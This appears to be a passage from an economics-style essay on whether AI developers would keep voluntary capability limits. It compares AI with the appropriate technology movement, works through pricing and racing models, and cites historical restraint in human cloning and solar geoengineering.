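Goodwill seems as fragile in AI as it was in the appropriate technology movement. In June 2026, four months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for binding regulation. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that he thought existing transparency laws were not enough and wanted the release of frontier models "blocked or reversed" if they fell short of high safety standards. In September he called for "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing AI development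 so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that other company heads, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon supported him. But such public support requires little of a company and is easy to withdraw.

### Where the two cases differ

Schumacher's group asked poor people to use simpler tools for their own good, whereas most limits on AI protect people other than the user. AI users therefore have even less reason to accept a limit, just as households in Bihar had little reason to refuse coal power that benefited them but left the world worse off. But this difference also makes compulsion easier to justify. Few people would defend a law that made farmers use treadle pumps for their own benefit, but governments often ban products that injure others.

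Engineers had to invent most of the movement's tools, while a developer can make a limited AI system from a capable one. Manufacturers have long made limited products this way. In 1990 IBM sold a cheaper version of its usual laser printer, the same machine with extra chips that halved its speed (University of Groningen, *Damaged goods*, 2017). Deneckere and McAfee (1996) showed in *Damaged Goods* that firms may do this to charge different customers different prices, and that it can leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

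It doesn't always pay, though. McAfee, in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, found that selling a damaged version is unprofitable if it is worth the same fraction of the full version to every customer. Suppose an AI developer has two customers and no running costs:

| Version | Value to a security firm | Value to a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 4 |
| Model that is 40% less useful for everything | 6 | 2.4 |
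| Model without hacking skills | 3 | 4 |

If the developer sells only the full model, it does best by charging 10 and selling only to the security firm. If it added the generally weaker model at 2.4, the shop would buy it, but the security firm could gain 3.6 by buying it too. To keep the firm on the full model, the developer would have to cut that model's price to 6.4, and would earn only 8.8 in total. If it instead adds the model without hacking skills, it earns 14, because the shop pays 4 for that model and the security firm still pays 10 for the full one.

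Narrow limits can therefore be good business, as long as the developer also sells the full version to somebody. If it sold only the model without hacking skills, it would earn at most 6. The developer also can't distinguish a security firm from a criminal by price alone, so it would still have to check its customers. And if it can add a limit easily, it can usually remove that limit without much difficulty when a rival gains ground.

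Restraint would be easier in AI because fewer companies are involved. By the early 1980s more than 1,000 organisations were working on appropriate technology, according to Real Life's *Appropriate Measures*, but none of them could stop a workshop or an importer from selling something better. Only a handful of companies can build frontier models, so they could reach an agreement more easily, and a government could inspect them more easily. This advantage shrinks as open-weight developers catch up.

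Investors play the role in AI that donors played in the appropriate technology movement, and this mostly works against restraint. Donors let the movement's groups keep working on devices that few people bought. Investors are less likely to tolerate a product that loses customers, especially because of a limit the company chose. Some donors do support limited AI. Yoshua Bengio's donor-funded laboratory, LawZero, can design a system that no customer has asked for, but like the movement's groups, it risks finishing a prototype that nobody adopts.

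The last difference is how soon a more powerful alternative becomes widely available. Treadle pumps had about a decade before cheap diesel engines became common in Bangladesh, while open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking in roughly half a year. A limit on AI therefore has less time to do any good, though a few months may be enough for a specific job such as fixing software flaws.

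### When would a developer hold back alone?

These differences can be combined in a simple condition. A developer that cares only about its own interests keeps a limit if:

share × (harm avoided − harm rivals restore) + penalty for breaking the limit > profit lost

A developer's share of the harm is the part that would fall on the developer itself, for instance through damage to its reputation. Suppose a limit would prevent harm worth 100 if nobody else offered the capability, but rivals do offer it and cause 80 per cent of that harm anyway. This would happen if, for example, the harm were spread evenly over 30 months and a rival released an unrestricted model after six. The limit then prevents harm worth 20. If the developer's share is 2 per cent, it gains 0.4. If the limit also reduces its profit by 5, the developer will keep it only if the penalty for breaking it is above 4.6.

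For the public, preventing harm worth 20 may be well worth a loss of 5 in profit, depending on how much users lose as well. The developer breaks the limit anyway because 98 per cent of the benefit goes to other people. The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what matters most:

| Situation | Harm prevented | Developer's gain | Profit lost | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
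| The example above | 20 | 0.4 | 5 | More than 4.6 |
| Rivals restore nothing | 100 | 2 | 5 | More than 3 |
| Few customers notice the limit | 20 | 0.4 | 0.3 | None |

Getting rivals to accept the limit helps, but each developer can still have an incentive to break it. Suppose every developer agrees to the limit and each loses only 1 in profit, because customers have nowhere else to go. Each gains 2, so all prefer the agreement to no limit. But if one could earn an extra 5 by breaking the agreement while the others kept to it, it would give up only 2. The agreement would therefore still need a penalty above 3 to deter developers from breaking it.

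The penalty could be a fine, a lost government contract, resignations by staff who joined because of the company's promises, or liability for the harm its model causes. In the first example, liability for 5 per cent of the original harm of 100 would be enough to make the developer keep the limit. Some executives also care about strangers for their own sake, which in effect raises the developer's share. But if rivals restored 80 per cent of the harm, that share would have to exceed 25 per cent for the developer to keep the limit without a penalty.

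### Races between developers

The condition assumes that the rivals' behaviour is fixed and that the developer bears only a small part of the harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who react to each other and get nothing if there is a disaster, and finds that they may still take large risks.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

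Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives:

*s* = μ / (*en*)

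If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas for three levels of information.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

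More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here, though extra teams can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. So it helps that there are few frontier developers, and it would help further if they minded losing to each other less. Surprisingly, information about capability can also raise the risk, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate.

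This model describes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh model such responses with two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research moves forward at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, they can keep each other to a safe pace without government intervention, and constant racing is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other.

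However, the risk may have to be very high. Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both raced, and by 10 per cent if both kept to the pace of safety research. By the model's formula, the firms would be better off keeping to that pace only if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 10 per cent a year. A much smaller risk could be unacceptable to the public, whose losses these firms ignore.

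Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. They find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Their model seems the better guide for AI, since developers watch each other and keep unreleased AI models. It may still be too optimistic, because safety research in it advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves researchers less time to study AI models at each level of capability.

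In the experimental game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Companies have much more at stake than players in an experiment, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the same pattern in a model of two countries. The leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the country behind is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. A limit that only the leader keeps would not remove that temptation.

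### Technologies that people did hold back

The appropriate technology movement may be the wrong comparison for some questions about voluntary limits on AI. It asked people to use simpler tools but never tried to stop anyone else from making better ones. Its history is therefore more useful for predicting how customers will react to limited AI than whether developers can refrain from building or selling something. Technologies that people deliberately held back are more relevant to the second question.

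Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, lists dozens of such cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember dangerous weapons that exist more easily than ones nobody built. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a shorter list of valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics appear to have slowed.

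Some of the cases on these lists are unconvincing. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as likely a cause. He accepts that the reasons for restraint are often hard to separate, and that some technologies looked unworkable or too expensive. Human cloning and geoengineering are better tests of restraint because both looked feasible.

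In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Others cloned human embryos in 2013 and live monkeys in 2018. Yet in *Human reproductive cloning*, Greely (2020), a Stanford law professor, knew of no credible attempt to produce a cloned baby since Dolly, even though many countries had never banned it. Greely called this "a real mystery". Grace points out that countries held back without explicitly coordinating.

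Several things probably sustained this restraint. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, and large majorities oppose it in polls, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning*. The United States has no federal law against it, but the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over it and said it would refuse permission on safety grounds, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. Cloning is also unreliable. The monkey researchers needed about 80 embryos to produce two live births. A scientist who tried it on people would also risk disgrace or even prison. In 2019 China sentenced He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of embryos that became babies, to three years in prison.

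Demand may matter more than any of these. In Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, Greely said he saw "no good reason" to make human clones. Gene editing has a clearer use, because it might spare children from inherited diseases, and restraint is already under pressure. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the New York start-up Origin Genomics wants to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

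The second case, solar geoengineering, would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from Grace's research group, AI Impacts, puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country could gain tens of billions of dollars a year by itself. The study found that large countries held back because too little research had been done to know whether the risks were small. Most climate scientists opposed that research, which made it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments.

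A norm among scientists can weaken quickly. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. The start-up Stardust has since raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments, Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly see geoengineering as a source of strategic advantage, while regulation lags behind.

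Both cases fit the condition for a developer acting alone. A scientist who gave up cloning lost little income and avoided a severe penalty. No company could charge the world for a cooler climate, so companies gave up little by staying out of geoengineering until governments looked like possible customers. AI developers, by contrast, already have paying customers, and AI Impacts expects them to capture the value of their technology more easily than geoengineers or nuclear plant builders could.

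Maas thinks other features that helped past efforts at restraint are absent or weaker in AI, including long development with no profitable products along the way, control of the technology by a single institution, and public aversion. Regulators can also see a nuclear plant under construction, while a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. Restraint may also have to be more complete for AI. The risk from nuclear plants grows roughly in proportion to their number, so a country that prevents half of them halves its risk. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, preventing half of such systems might achieve very little.

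### Were the movement's tools simply bad?

One objection is that the movement's record is irrelevant because its tools failed from being badly made, not from being limited. This is close to Polak's view that tinkerers ran the movement when it needed entrepreneurs. If he is right, the history of mud stoves gives little reason to expect a well-made AI model to fail because a few capabilities were removed.

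The objection is correct for some of the best-known failures. The Ghanaian stove and the PlayPump provide little evidence about whether people will accept a good product designed to do less.

Even appropriate technologies that worked well lost users. The treadle pump lost them to diesel engines, and Bihar's solar microgrids lost them to the grid. Subsidies helped both rivals, so these cases can't show that people left for extra capability alone. But AI customers may also find the more capable rival cheaper, since prices for a given level of capability have been falling fast.

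The outlook for limited AI improves if the comparison leaves out the badly designed tools. A chatbot without hacking skills may stay in use as oral rehydration salts have, since a shopkeeper, for example, would probably never need those skills. A model with a cap on its overall capability is more like the treadle pump, because its users would reach the limit whenever they had a harder job to do.
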